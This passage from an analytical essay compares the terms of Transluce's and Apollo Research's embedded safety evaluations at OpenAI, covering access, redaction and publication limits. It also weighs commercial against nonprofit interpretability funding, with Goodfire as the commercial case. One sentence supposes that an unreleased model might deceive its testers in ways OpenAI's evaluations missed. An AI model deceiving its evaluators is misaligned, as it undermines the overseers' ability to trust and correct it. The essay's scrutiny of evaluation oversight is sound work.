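Transluce published its terms on 13 November, three days before OpenAI's announcement. Its staff were to start six weeks of work at OpenAI in early December, with access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only. They can run some of their own tools and tests on these models. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The people Transluce sends also need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

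Transluce has editorial control over the final report, but OpenAI will see it before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. A stricter condition bars Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models, which outsiders have no other way to examine, though anyone with an account can at least question a released model. Transluce could not tell the public, for example, if it found that an unreleased model deceived its testers in ways OpenAI's evaluations had missed.

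The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to it. Transluce will also publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it can disclose whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions. These rights make it harder to present a redacted report as complete, though they don't replace the missing evidence. They also address what readers will be told when something is left out, which Goodfire's arrangement leaves vague.

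Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger effort, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo considers the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work essential. Under its terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

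Other researchers thought the programme was too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that talking to staff helps evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

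Transluce stated, before anyone raised this main objection, that its access was not comparable to an employee's. It plans a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but the two sides have not agreed on the details.

The pilot follows the plan Transluce set out at its 2024 launch. In their founding letter, Steinhardt and Schwettmann promised to release Transluce's technology as open source and to use it first on open-weight models, where anyone could check the analysis. Transluce would then work with AI companies and governments to bring private assessments up to the public standard. Releasing open tools first strengthens Transluce's bargaining position, because it has something to offer the public even if a developer denies it access. Readers can also judge the methods on open models when they can't see the evidence from closed ones.

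### Would anyone else have paid?

One argument for commercial interpretability is that customers pay for infrastructure and research that grants would not fund. Goodfire raised $200 million in its two funding rounds, about 18 times the $11 million that Transluce was trying to raise at the end of 2025. A charity seems unlikely to fund several kinds of biology and robotics research, a platform for trillion-parameter models and a team to look after customers all at once.

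But much of the work cost far less than that. A modest grant could have paid for Transluce's neuron descriptions or Tilde's coding SAEs. Organizations without venture funding can work on even very large models, as Transluce has done with trillion-parameter models.

Customers often supplied research problems that grants couldn't. Rakuten's SAE probe beat the probe on raw activations under a combination of conditions that no benchmark had included, and Benchify's overloaded prompt was a similarly unusual test for Tilde. Both suppliers published the results, so other researchers learned that the earlier findings had exceptions.

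The Mayo Clinic project went further by releasing a public dataset. Commercial work can add to open research when the customer has no reason to keep the results secret or, as with Arc and Mayo, has a reason to share them. But the published projects are an unrepresentative sample, because a company that commissioned a study of its own private model and disliked the findings would have little reason to let Goodfire publish them.

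Investors, not customers, probably paid for a good part of Goodfire's research. Balsam said the company was not making significant money from Silico, and the income from its larger contracts is not public. Unlike most donors, investors expect the company to become worth much more than they paid, which makes it risky to rely on any one product it offers cheaply; Ember, for example, lasted about 14 months.

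Donations don't guarantee continued development either. Transluce had no investors to satisfy, yet it stopped visibly developing Monitor. The two kinds of funding are also not clearly separate, because more than a third of Transluce's 2025 revenue came from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose wealth depends partly on how well those companies do.

### What went private

The opposite argument is that companies like Goodfire draw people and know-how away from public tools, but the evidence that they draw away people is weak. McGrath came from DeepMind, and The Information reports that Cammarata once worked at OpenAI, so researchers like them may well otherwise work for a large AI company. Some large companies share their tools, as DeepMind did with Gemma Scope, but they also have private models to work on. If Goodfire had sold itself to OpenAI, its researchers would have become less available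 to everyone else.

The decline of public steering tools is also weak evidence for the argument. DeepMind's team cut back its work on SAEs and Transluce moved to transcripts, though neither had a feature API to protect. Goodfire was responding to many of the same results when it stopped selling steering, so its commercial interests at most sped up a change that was happening anyway.

The loss of know-how is more serious. A paper usually describes the method that worked and perhaps a few that didn't. To use the method on a new model, a researcher also needs to know which layer to try first, which result is probably a bug and when to give up. Goodfire's researchers wrote this knowledge into Silico's instructions, and it is a large part of what customers pay for. If Goodfire published everything, a rival could copy the instructions into a general coding agent within a day.

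Silico may also widen the gap as people use it. Goodfire's licence to use customers' workflow data allows it to learn from all their experiments, including failed ones, while other researchers learn only from the projects that users decide to share. An open platform could collect and publish the same information, but its users would have to agree to make their failed experiments public.

Goodfire has shared some of this know-how through *You and Your Research Agent* and the basic notebook tool it released for agents. It is hard to judge how much it has withheld. One test would be to give a general coding agent Goodfire's published papers and that notebook tool, set it the same tasks as Silico on the same open-weight model, and have researchers grade the results blind. If the two did about equally well, the public would have lost little, and Goodfire's customers would mainly be paying for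 someone to run the machines.
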